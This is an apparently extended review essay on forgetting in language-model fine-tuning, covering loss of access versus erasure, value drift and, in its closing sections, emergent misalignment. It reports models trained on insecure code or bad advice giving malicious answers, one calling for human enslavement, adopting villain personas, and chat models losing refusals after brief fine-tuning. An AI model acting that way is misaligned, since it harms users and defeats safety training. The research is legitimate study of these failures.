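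The usual penalty on KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), does little to prevent this. It averages over the answers of the trained model q, so it is barely affected by answers that q no longer gives. Suppose the starting model p splits its answers 70/30 between two methods. If training removes the second method altogether, KL(q ‖ p) is only −log 0.7 = 0.36 nats, whereas KL(p ‖ q) grows without limit as the second method's probability approaches zero. Nguyen and colleagues used KL(p ‖ q) as the penalty and trained only on problems where the model's most probable answer was wrong. With many attempts allowed, the resulting models did better than those trained with GRPO in all 12 combinations. Because the penalty and the choice of problems changed together, the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

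### Starting from a base model

Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both started with instruction-tuned models. The drops they report therefore measure drift from an assistant, as in *CapTrack*, and don't include anything that instruction tuning had already removed.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and trained the copies on math, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left scores on six benchmarks outside math essentially unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average, even when the model saw about 23 different solutions to each problem. This drop shows that the scores had room to fall, although small models often score too close to chance to lose much.

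The experiment extends the finding to models with no separate instruction-tuning stage. The pretraining text was 20 percent math and included a collection of instructions with answers, so the experiment does not test models that have seen only ordinary human writing.

Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning straight from the base model improved math scores, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 32. The score over 32 attempts declined slightly only when reinforcement learning followed supervised training. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the questions refines what it knows, while one that has not must find its own. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, whose Qwen models had not gone through instruction tuning either. But those models had trained on a lot of math, probably including worked solutions, and could already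 solve most of the problems given enough attempts. The 1-billion-parameter model had much more to gain. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, for example, reinforcement learning raised its one-attempt score on grade-school math from about 2 to 18 percent. (This figure excludes the runs on such early copies that failed to improve at all.) A model that gains that much may lose old solutions without its total score falling.

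### Dispositions and the reward

None of these experiments tested whether a model would still respond as people do in a situation with no right answer. The closest tests are the two safety datasets in *Retaining by Doing*, whose scores were averaged with those for knowledge and math. The behavior they test, like Llama 2's refusals, comes largely from post-training.

The mechanism gives some reason to expect dispositions to survive unrelated training. If a model is rewarded only for correct sums and changes little while learning to produce them, its advice about friends and employers may well stay the same. It is less clear how far this holds for larger models and longer training. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated only the supervised part of their experiment on larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, and found the same forgetting. They leave open whether the link between KL divergence and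 forgetting holds for the largest models.

Reinforcement learning may not preserve a disposition when the reward concerns that disposition. Before its training, the customer-service model advised telling the manager about the unsold food in 15 percent of its replies. If the company rewards only that advice, the closest model that always gives it produces the same replies as that 15 percent, in the same relative proportions, and no others. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only −log 0.15, or 1.90 nats for a whole reply. On-policy training could reach a model like this with hardly any effect on exam scores, but the model would no longer give the advice it used to give most often, which was to talk to the friend.

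## Abilities that disappear and return

A model may stop giving a correct answer because further training overwrote the information in its weights (erasure), or because the information is still there but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out (loss of access). A single test can't distinguish the two, because the model fails either way. For example, the Qwen models that almost stopped writing code for math problems could have lost the skill or only the habit. To find out, researchers try to recover the lost ability, but they must make sure they haven't simply retaught it.

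### Savings

The oldest method comes from psychology. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by how much faster a person relearned something than they had first learned it. Psychologists call this difference savings.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied this method to the addition network that forgot sums containing a one when it learned sums containing a two. They repeated the experiment with 16 sums of each kind, then retrained the network on the sums containing a one, mixed with sums containing a three, nearly all of which were new to it. Accuracy on the sums containing a one rose from 12.5 percent to 86.3 percent after three rounds of retraining and 97.5 percent after five.

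Over the first 25 rounds taken together, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A fresh network that trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily, so the advantage must have come from the earlier training. The savings were smaller than the jump from 12.5 to 97.5 percent suggests, because over the same five rounds the network did about equally well on the threes.

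A single test can fail to detect learning as well as memory. *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting* (Bell and Lawrence, 2021) describes experiments in which people who had practiced one visual task learned a similar one faster, even when they were no better at it at first.

The choice of measure can also change which training method appears to cause the most forgetting. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) compared four optimizers, which are rules for turning a network's errors into changes to its weights. Small networks learned to tell apart two kinds of handwritten digit, then two other kinds, then the first two again, moving on each time their accuracy had stayed at 90 percent for five steps. Retention was the accuracy on the first pair right after the network had mastered the second, and relearning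 was how much faster the network mastered the first pair the second time. RMSProp had by far the best retention, plain stochastic gradient descent was best at relearning, and the more modern Adam did badly on both.

With pictures of clothing instead of digits, retention was below 0.1 percent for all four optimizers, but relearning still differed among them. Random guessing among the four labels would have scored 25 percent, so these networks must have almost always answered with one of the two new labels. Their retention scores therefore don't show whether they could still tell the old kinds of clothing apart.

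Measuring relearning as the ratio of first learning time to relearning time also favors methods that were slow at first. An optimizer that needs 300 steps to learn a task and 100 to relearn it has a ratio of 3, while one that needs 120 and then 60 has a ratio of only 2, although it relearned faster. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting retention and relearning together. They tested only shallow networks on small tasks, so their ranking of optimizers may not hold for language models.

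### Other prompts and other examples

Changing the prompt is the cleanest way to look for a lost ability, because it doesn't change the weights. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) cites work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which a different prompt restored capabilities that language models had lost. If a new prompt restores an ability without containing the answer or teaching the skill, the weights must still hold that ability. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, since another prompt might have worked. InstructGPT's supervised version is a likely example of loss of access, because worked examples in the prompt brought its score on one reading test back to GPT-3's level.

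Retraining changes the weights, so the researcher has to check that the retraining data didn't supply the answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, did this with invented people. Each person had a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a model first on statements about 100,000 people, then on questions and answers about the same people, and finally on questions and answers about 20,000 new ones.

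In the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent, and it later rose to only about 20 percent. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model saved at various points, retrained each once on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The copies from the first 150 steps still scored nearly 100 percent, and the copy from the end of training scored 96 percent.

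One invented person's birthday cannot be inferred from another's, so the retraining could only have taught the model to answer such questions again, not the answers it was tested on. This makes the result stronger evidence than savings, where researchers test the network on the same items it relearns. The recovery was also larger than it appears from the scores, because the fall to 10 percent counts answers whose first token was right, while the recovery counts only answers that were right throughout. However, the retraining used half of the old questions, so the experiment does not show that a few examples would have been enough.

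Zheng and colleagues explain the result by separating a model's knowledge from its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They write performance as the sum of the two, but a product seems to fit better, since a model with nearly all the knowledge and little of the alignment scored 10 percent. Changes in the weights support this account. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier training on questions, while later steps changed them in different directions. The early steps therefore seem to have undone the question training specifically. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised final accuracy on old questions from 11 to 44 percent, compared with at most 22 percent for other remedies. Since about 96 percent was recoverable, even the model with frozen layers gave less than half of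 the recoverable answers.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 assistant on eight tasks in turn. Its accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and rebounded when it trained on later tasks.

### Recall that returns without the old facts

Palit and colleagues reproduced such a rebound under controlled conditions. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They had randomly split the possible answers for each attribute between the groups, half to each, so that, for example, people in A came from one set of cities and people in B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people without repeating any of the old ones.

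When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A dropped sharply, partly recovered and then slowly declined. In a version of the model with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53 percent by step 30, rose to 93 percent and later fell to 75 percent. Nothing in the training data could have taught the model the facts about A again, so most of them must have remained in the model when recall was at its lowest.

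At the lowest point of the collapse, the model without feed-forward layers recalled only 12 percent of the facts about A. But for 86 percent of all the facts about A, it still ranked the correct city first among the cities in A's half. Most of its errors came from ranking cities from the other half above the correct one.

Suppose that a model completing "The hometown of Ana Ruiz is" gives a score of 8 to Boston, the correct answer, 5 to Denver and 3 to Leeds. Converted to probabilities, these scores give Boston 95 percent. Now suppose that the new people all come from one half of the cities, which includes Leeds but not Boston or Denver, and that fine-tuning adds 6 points to every city in that half. Leeds now scores 9 and becomes the model's top answer. Boston's probability falls to 27 percent, and the loss on it rises from 0.05 to 1.33 nats. But Boston is still 20 times as probable as Denver,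 and subtracting the 6 points would restore the correct answer.

How much a model seems to have forgotten therefore depends on when it is tested. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the lowest point came anywhere between step 34 and step 100. In each case, the model had learned about 40 percent of the new facts by then. Testing all these runs at step 50 would have compared them at different stages of the collapse.

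### The common shift

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a model simple enough to analyze. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ.

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, such as what questions about hometowns have in common, and eᵢ is specific to one person. The number α determines how much the keys share. One weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the question inside the network. The network then normalizes this state, which means rescaling it to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into a score for every possible answer.

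When the network learns a new fact, its first matrix changes, and the hidden state of every other fact moves in proportion to how much the two keys overlap. The personal parts of the keys are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. To a good approximation, each old hidden state h therefore moves at the rate

dh/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states, averaged over those facts. If the new answers all lie in one half, the errors agree on pushing toward that half, and δ̄ is large. If the answers come from both halves, the errors mostly cancel. Tomihari's explanation of growing confidence in reinforcement learning relies on a similar spillover between contexts.

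All the old hidden states thus move together, which Palit and colleagues call the common shift. Normalization makes the effect stronger because it fixes the total length of each hidden state. If the part specific to a fact has length σ and the shift has length s, the specific part keeps only σ/√(s² + σ²) of its size. A shift 1.1 times as long as the specific part would shrink that part by a third, and two states with unrelated specific parts would have a cosine similarity of 0.55. Palit and colleagues measured a reduction of about a third and an average similarity of 0.54 at the bottom of the collapse in the simple model.

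Normalization also reverses the shift. Palit and colleagues derive the equation

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ₁ − sγ₂) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2),

in which d is the number of entries in a hidden state. The margin γ₁ measures how much the shared direction favors the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and γ₂ measures the same for the specific parts. Once the network has learned which half the new answers lie in, γ₁ is close to zero, so the sign of γ₂ decides what happens. At first the specific parts point to wrong answers, γ₂ is negative and the shift grows, because shrinking those parts reduces the error. After the network has learned the individual facts, γ₂ is positive, because shrinking the specific parts now does harm. Training then reduces the shift for the new facts and, through the shared direction, for the old ones as well. Without normalization the γ₂ term disappears, and the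 old facts never come back.

The slow erosion has a different cause. New facts with similar keys also shift each old state slightly, and nothing in the equations shifts it back, so this part of the forgetting is erasure. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in the transformer by averaging the change in scores over all the facts about A that concern the same attribute, then subtracting that average from the scores for each fact. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The average is the same for everyone in A, so subtracting it gives the model no information about where any one person comes from.

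In the simple model, repeating old material mainly protected access to the old facts. When 16 of the 128 old facts stayed in the training data, recall of the other 112 at its lowest point was 50 percent instead of 17, but their final recall was only 62 percent instead of 54. The pretraining updates that restored InstructGPT's benchmark scores may have worked partly by preventing a general shift toward the style of the contractors' preferred replies, though nobody has tested this.

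### Removing one direction from a real model

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters, on new facts and tracked 422 real facts that it had mostly recalled before. In some runs the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, nationalities and languages. In others they were about real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

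Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 percent of the old facts. To undo the common shift, they took the difference between each weight matrix in the model's layers and its starting version, wrote it as a sum of simple patterns, and removed the largest pattern. That pattern made up about 15 percent of a typical difference, measured by squared size. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing.

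| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Recall of the old facts about invented people fell sharply, then partly recovered through training alone. Recall of the facts about real products kept falling. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product partly indicates the manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training does not remove it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and all the evidence comes from one pretrained model.

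By step 400, recall had dropped by 49 points in the runs with invented people, and the edit restored 32 of them. In the runs with real products, recall had dropped by 32 points, and the edit restored 24. Loss of access therefore explains about 65 percent of the apparent forgetting with invented people and 75 percent with real products. The rest may come from erasure, or from a part of the shift that a single pattern per matrix doesn't capture.

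The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, but it did more than undo part of the training. In the runs with real products, Palit and colleagues compared the edited and ordinary models at points where both recalled the same share of the new facts. When each recalled 34 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old ones and the ordinary model recalled 73 percent. When each recalled 66 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79 percent of the old ones and the ordinary model recalled 72 percent. The edited model's advantage was smaller late in training.

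Fine-tuning also raised the model's loss on a sample of about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text, and the edit kept that loss close to its starting value. A rise in pretraining loss, like a drop in correct answers, can therefore come largely from lost access, so researchers can't tell from either measure alone whether an ability is gone or only inaccessible.

Some facts were inaccessible even before the fine-tuning, so a score measured at that point can underestimate what a model knows. During the first 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87 to about 93 percent, although none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model had initially missed 54 of the 422 facts, but for 47 of those it already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer, and only a continuation that wasn't an answer ranked higher. Every fact it gained was one of these 47.

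### Elasticity

These experiments concern facts, whereas Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied tendencies, such as writing in a favorable tone or replying safely. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return a model to the distribution it learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues state their theory in terms of compression, which is equivalent to loss. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the average code length per token is the loss in bits instead of nats. A loss of 2.30 nats per token, for example, is 3.32 bits. Their main theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset and a smaller one. Adding a much smaller third dataset worsens compression on both original datasets, roughly in inverse proportion to their sizes. If the pretraining data were 500 times as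 large as the alignment data, the loss on the alignment data would change about 500 times as much as the loss on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem treats all three datasets as one mixture, so it doesn't account for the order in which the model learned them. In practice, order matters a great deal. The addition network learned two equally large sets of sums, and it lost the sums involving 1 because it had learned them first. The theorem gives a reason to expect small datasets to be fragile, but it doesn't describe how developers train an assistant in successive stages.

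Ji and colleagues trained models toward a tendency and then toward its opposite. Models with more training in the original tendency scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. In all models, the fall later slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast part as a return to the pretraining distribution and the slow part as resistance to leaving it. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

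Ordinary learning could also explain a fall that starts fast and then slows, since it makes its easiest gains first. It doesn't explain as easily why the models with the most original training ended lowest. But a score for tone doesn't show whether a model is returning to its old distribution or moving somewhere new. A more direct test would be to train the model on unrelated material and track its KL divergence from the base model.

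Ji and colleagues also compared how easily a model learned to imitate an earlier version of itself with how easily the earlier version learned to imitate the later one. Imitating the earlier version gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two losses are also measured on different texts, and one text may be easier to predict.

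If elasticity is real, it supports part of the argument from pretraining, because it implies that post-training covers up earlier tendencies without removing them. It would also help explain why the model in *Helpfulness Hurts* lost its recently acquired compassion toward animals, though not why that compassion survived training on programming data. But the pretraining distribution contains harsh film reviews as well as kind ones, so a return to it would restore both good and bad human tendencies.

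### From facts to dispositions

It is harder to show that a disposition has survived than that a fact such as a birthday has. Zheng and colleagues report that a chat model lost its refusals of harmful requests after a little further training and regained nearly all of them after a brief retraining on new refusals. They take this as evidence that the original safety training was still in the weights. But refusals resemble one another, so the retraining may have taught the model to refuse again from scratch. Birthdays avoid this problem because learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. One could test for relearning from scratch by giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned to refuse and comparing how quickly the two models learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg used the threes for the same kind of comparison.

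The common shift suggests another test, which needs no retraining. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, new answers overtook the old ones, but the old ones kept their order relative to each other. Before its training, the customer-service model recommended talking to the friend in 60 of 100 replies, staying silent in 25 and telling the manager in 15. Afterward, it recommended telling the manager in 85, talking to the friend in 15 and staying silent in none. If training had only added a bonus to telling the manager, the other two kinds of advice would have kept their 60-to-25 ratio, with about 11 replies recommending talking to the friend and 4 staying silent. At that ratio, 15 such replies would include none recommending silence only about 0.5 percent of the time. Something specific to staying silent therefore probably changed as well, and a common shift toward official advice can't be the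 whole explanation.

The company could also retrain a copy of the model on people's replies to unrelated dilemmas, about noisy neighbors or borrowed money, and then ask about the unsold food. If the copy returned to roughly 60, 25 and 15, the proportions probably came from the weights, because the retraining replies don't mention the shop. If it didn't, the test would be inconclusive. Li and colleagues' chat models still predicted text worse than their base models did after being retrained on it, and even that did not prove that anything had been erased.

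A successful recovery would show that the model still contains information about what people advise, but not that it is disposed to give that advice. This difference matters less for a fact, because a developer who wants the birthday can look for a prompt that brings it out. But a disposition is what the model tends to do across many situations, so one that appears only after retraining is at most a latent capacity. The company's customers use the model without the retraining, and 85 of every 100 replies about the unsold food still recommend telling the manager.

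## Default behavior that changes while benchmark scores hold

Customers experience a model's default behavior, so a study of forgetting should measure both defaults and abilities, separately. Thede and colleagues designed CapTrack to do this. After legal training, their 80-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its scores on the MMLU-Pro exam and on IFEval's explicit instructions (up 0.7 percent), so a developer who ran only those two benchmarks would have found no forgetting. But the model had become less robust across languages, and its verbosity had fallen by 4.3 percent.

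### Competence, defaults and execution

CapTrack sorts 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, into three groups:

- CAN is what a model can do with ideal prompting, including knowledge, reasoning, and robustness to rewording and to other languages.
- WILL is what it does by default, including whether it answers at all, how many of the relevant points it covers, and how long and how heavily formatted its replies are.
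- HOW is how reliably it carries out instructions, such as using a required format, calling a software tool or keeping to an earlier commitment.

When a customer asks a model about a refund, CAN covers whether the model knows the store's policy, WILL covers whether it volunteers an exception that would help the customer, and HOW covers whether it answers in the two sentences the customer asked for.

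In practice, the tests separate these less cleanly. Each competence test uses fixed prompts, not the best possible ones, so a lower score may still reflect loss of access. The models always gave their most probable reply, so the tests of defaults can't detect the loss of less common replies if the usual reply stays the same.

Thede and colleagues used two methods to train seven assistants from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on either legal or medical data. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them from the new field. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, used 126,000 pairs of replies, 40 percent of them from the new field. The table gives average changes from the starting models after supervised fine-tuning on legal data.

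| Measure | Group | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | little change | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Coverage of relevant points | WILL | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Compliance with incomplete requests | WILL | little change | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Verbosity | WILL | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | WILL | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Instruction following | HOW | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

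Supervised fine-tuning also reduced competence. The losses in knowledge and skills came mainly from math and programming, and Llama's robustness across languages fell by 29.4 percent. Use of supplied context and factual grounding hardly changed. DPO came closer to changing only default behavior. It largely preserved knowledge and lowered Llama's reasoning score by only 1.2 percent, but Llama's refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1 percent. When Thede and colleagues matched the two methods for amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate, the average decline was 12.7 percent with supervised fine-tuning and 2.7 percent with DPO.

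The finding that defaults change most depends partly on measuring change in relative terms. If the share of a model's replies that use tables falls from 10 percent to 5, the relative change is −50 percent, while a five-point drop in its exam score, from 70 percent to 65, is a relative change of only −7 percent. A 39 percent fall in verbosity is also hard to compare with an 11 percent fall in knowledge and skills, since a shorter reply may contain the same advice.

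To test incomplete requests, Thede and colleagues took long prompts that ended in a question and cut the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. They say the model should recognize that something is missing, but their score measures how often it attempts the task instead of refusing. A reply that points out the missing question could therefore fit their description of the right response and still count as a refusal. Gemma's 54.9 percent drop shows that its default behavior changed, but not that the new behavior is worse.

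A developer can't infer one kind of change from another. Across models and training runs, the typical absolute correlation between two of the measures was only 0.21. Models whose default behavior changed a lot often kept their competence when prompted appropriately, so Thede and colleagues attribute those changes to altered response preferences rather than lost skills.

A humanlike disposition could disappear in three ways. The model might forget it, so that no prompt brings it out. Training might overwrite it with a new default but leave the old behavior available on request. Or another character learned from human text might take the assistant's place. The CapTrack results mostly fit overwriting, but the overwritten behavior was not especially human. All seven models began as assistants, not base models, and earlier post-training had probably given them their long, heavily formatted answers.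 None of the study's tests of defaults resembles the dilemma about unsold food.

### Stances that change early in training

*Value Drifts* started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. The researchers fine-tuned each on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and an assistant that the paper says was mostly GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. At intervals, the models answered each of 550 questions five times. The questions covered 11 contested topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

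Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, mostly within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by 1 point and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. The models had picked up the stances of their training data, since about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks did not decline, so someone who looked only at those scores would have missed the change.

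The new stances came from the answers of other language models, so an assistant's default, not a human character, overwrote the old stances. The researchers did not ask the models to argue for positions they no longer took, so it is unknown whether the models also forgot the old stances. The "before" measurement is also uncertain, because it may depend on the cue (the word "Response:") that the researchers added to get answers from the base models. A model's stance on a survey-like question also does not establish how it would act, which raises the separate problem of whether such questionnaires are valid.

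Preference optimization usually changed the stances less, and the DPO formula explains why. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability of a reply y that takes stance s is the probability of the stance times the probability of that wording given the stance:

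π(y | x) = π(s | x) × π(y | s, x)

If both replies take the same stance, log π(s | x) appears in both halves of the bracket and cancels. DPO then directly trains the model to change its wording but not its stance. For example, if both replies in every pair told the shop worker to go to the manager, and judges preferred the more polite one, DPO would directly reward only politeness. *Value Drifts* found that most pairs in two popular preference datasets differed in style, length or tone but took nearly the same stance.

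The paper calls the resulting drift minimal, but some of its results are too large for that description. On climate change, the PPO algorithm raised the probability of support by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27, both more than the 15 points that Alpaca had added on immigration. DPO raised it by 1 point.

The researchers then built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive reply as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalizes moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed more drift. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's stances if the data contrast opposing views. The early influence of supervised fine-tuning is partly due to the datasets that developers use.

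### Honesty and kindness

How a speaker balances honesty against kindness is closer to a disposition in the everyday sense than an opinion on immigration is. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this balance in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, using a test that psychologists had already given to people. In the test, somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model chooses among eight phrases, such as "terrible" and "not amazing". People who want to be both informative and kind tend to describe a bad cake indirectly, with a phrase like "not amazing".

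The psychologists' formula gives each phrase u a utility when the speaker's true opinion is s:

U = ω₁ log P(s | u) + ω₂ E[stars | u] + ω₃ U₃(u)

P(s | u) is the probability that a listener infers the true opinion, and E[stars | u] is the rating the listener would expect. U₃ reflects the speaker's wish to be seen as striking a certain balance between honesty and kindness. Speakers choose phrases with higher utility more often, so researchers can estimate the weights ω from those choices.

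As an example that leaves out U₃, suppose "terrible" leads listeners to the right opinion with probability 0.82 and makes them expect 1.2 stars, while the corresponding values for "not amazing" are 0.35 and 2.1. With a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, "terrible" has the higher utility, 0.22 compared with −0.10. If the weights are reversed, "not amazing" has the higher utility, 1.16 compared with 0.78. Neither phrase is an error, so a test that counted right answers would not detect the change.

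Murthy and colleagues followed a Qwen and a Llama assistant through preference training with two feedback datasets and two algorithms. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Differences between the two starting models persisted and seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, which the researchers interpreted as a lasting effect of the base model and its pretraining data. That would support the argument from pretraining, but the developers had already instruction-tuned both models, so the differences could equally come from that earlier post-training. The new training adjusted an existing balance, and nothing in the results suggests that either model lost the ability to be tactful.

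### Bad code and malicious advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much larger change in behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and in one case called for the enslavement of humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to broadly harmful behavior. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. It didn't appear in control models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented in the conversation as educational.

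Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and trained a control on good answers in the same field. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the 240 answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers from models trained on harmful data were misaligned, while no control gave more than one misaligned answer out of 240.

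The malicious answers passed the coherence threshold, so they were not gibberish, but this is a weaker check on ability than an exam. Incoherent answers were also more common, at 4 to 18 percent compared with 1 to 8 percent in the controls. The evidence that skills survived is therefore stronger for the changes in stance than for emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the test is unrealistic and sensitive to its few questions and fixed thresholds. They also cite a study in which two people agreed with the same kind of judge 91 and 93 percent of the time.

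### Eroded safety training or a different character

One explanation is that the new training wears away the safety training an assistant received earlier. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* calls this an erosion of safety alignment in its subtitle. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that developers had trained to answer every request, without examples of refusals. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. It had little safety training to lose, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

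Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give wrong answers about code, health, law or car repair. The model became misaligned, though less so than a version without safety training. On-policy training like this tends to preserve benchmark scores, but it did not prevent misalignment. The misaligned models sometimes adopted another persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

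Wang and colleagues propose that training on bad advice strengthens malicious characters that the model learned in pretraining, because those characters make the bad advice more probable. Bayes' rule illustrates this in simplified form. Suppose a model initially gives odds of 1 to 999 that the writer of a program is malicious. A malicious writer hides a flaw in 50 percent of programs and an honest one leaves a flaw in 2 percent, so each flawed program multiplies the odds by 25. After three flawed programs, the odds are 25³/999, or about 16 to 1 in favor of malice. If a teacher has asked for a flawed program to show a class, an honest writer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds don't change, which fits the result of the educational control.

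Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and the calculation leaves out careless programmers, who would also write flawed code and are presumably more common than malicious ones. The argument explains why a model would stop acting like a competent, honest assistant, but not why it would become malicious instead of sloppy.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that tend to respond to particular kinds of text. They built it from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. This feature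 was already more active when 5 percent of the training examples were bad, but the behavioral probe did not detect misalignment until 25 percent were bad for health advice and 75 percent for code.

In the open models, Vetter and colleagues found related features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to remove an assistant's restrictions. Adding one of them to an aligned 27-billion-parameter Gemma model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, more than training on harmful advice had. Random features had almost no effect, and only a fifth of the chosen features produced coherent misalignment. The kind of misalignment also varied with the training data. GPT-4o trained on bad code more often mentioned control or violations of privacy, while versions trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

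Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the features to human writing by searching a million web documents for text that activated them. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary. The models' pretraining data are not public, so they used documents from an open collection. The match therefore does not prove that such texts created the features.

The researchers also trained models to give the documents as answers. Models trained on lightly edited documents gave at most 4.6 percent misaligned answers, and the run that reached that figure also gave 32 percent incoherent answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers from the same documents, training on them produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers and less than 10 percent incoherent ones. Training the same model on questions and answers made from random documents produced 4.0 percent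 misaligned answers. The content therefore mattered, but so did either its presentation as an assistant's reply or its machine-written style. The experiment can't separate those two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

Emergent misalignment is thus the best candidate for a case in which another character learned from human text replaces the model's default one. The argument from pretraining claims that models retain characters from human writing and that the character which survives post-training will be decent. Emergent misalignment supports the first claim and weakens the second. Training on human-written replies doesn't guarantee decency either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps on harmless human-written data.

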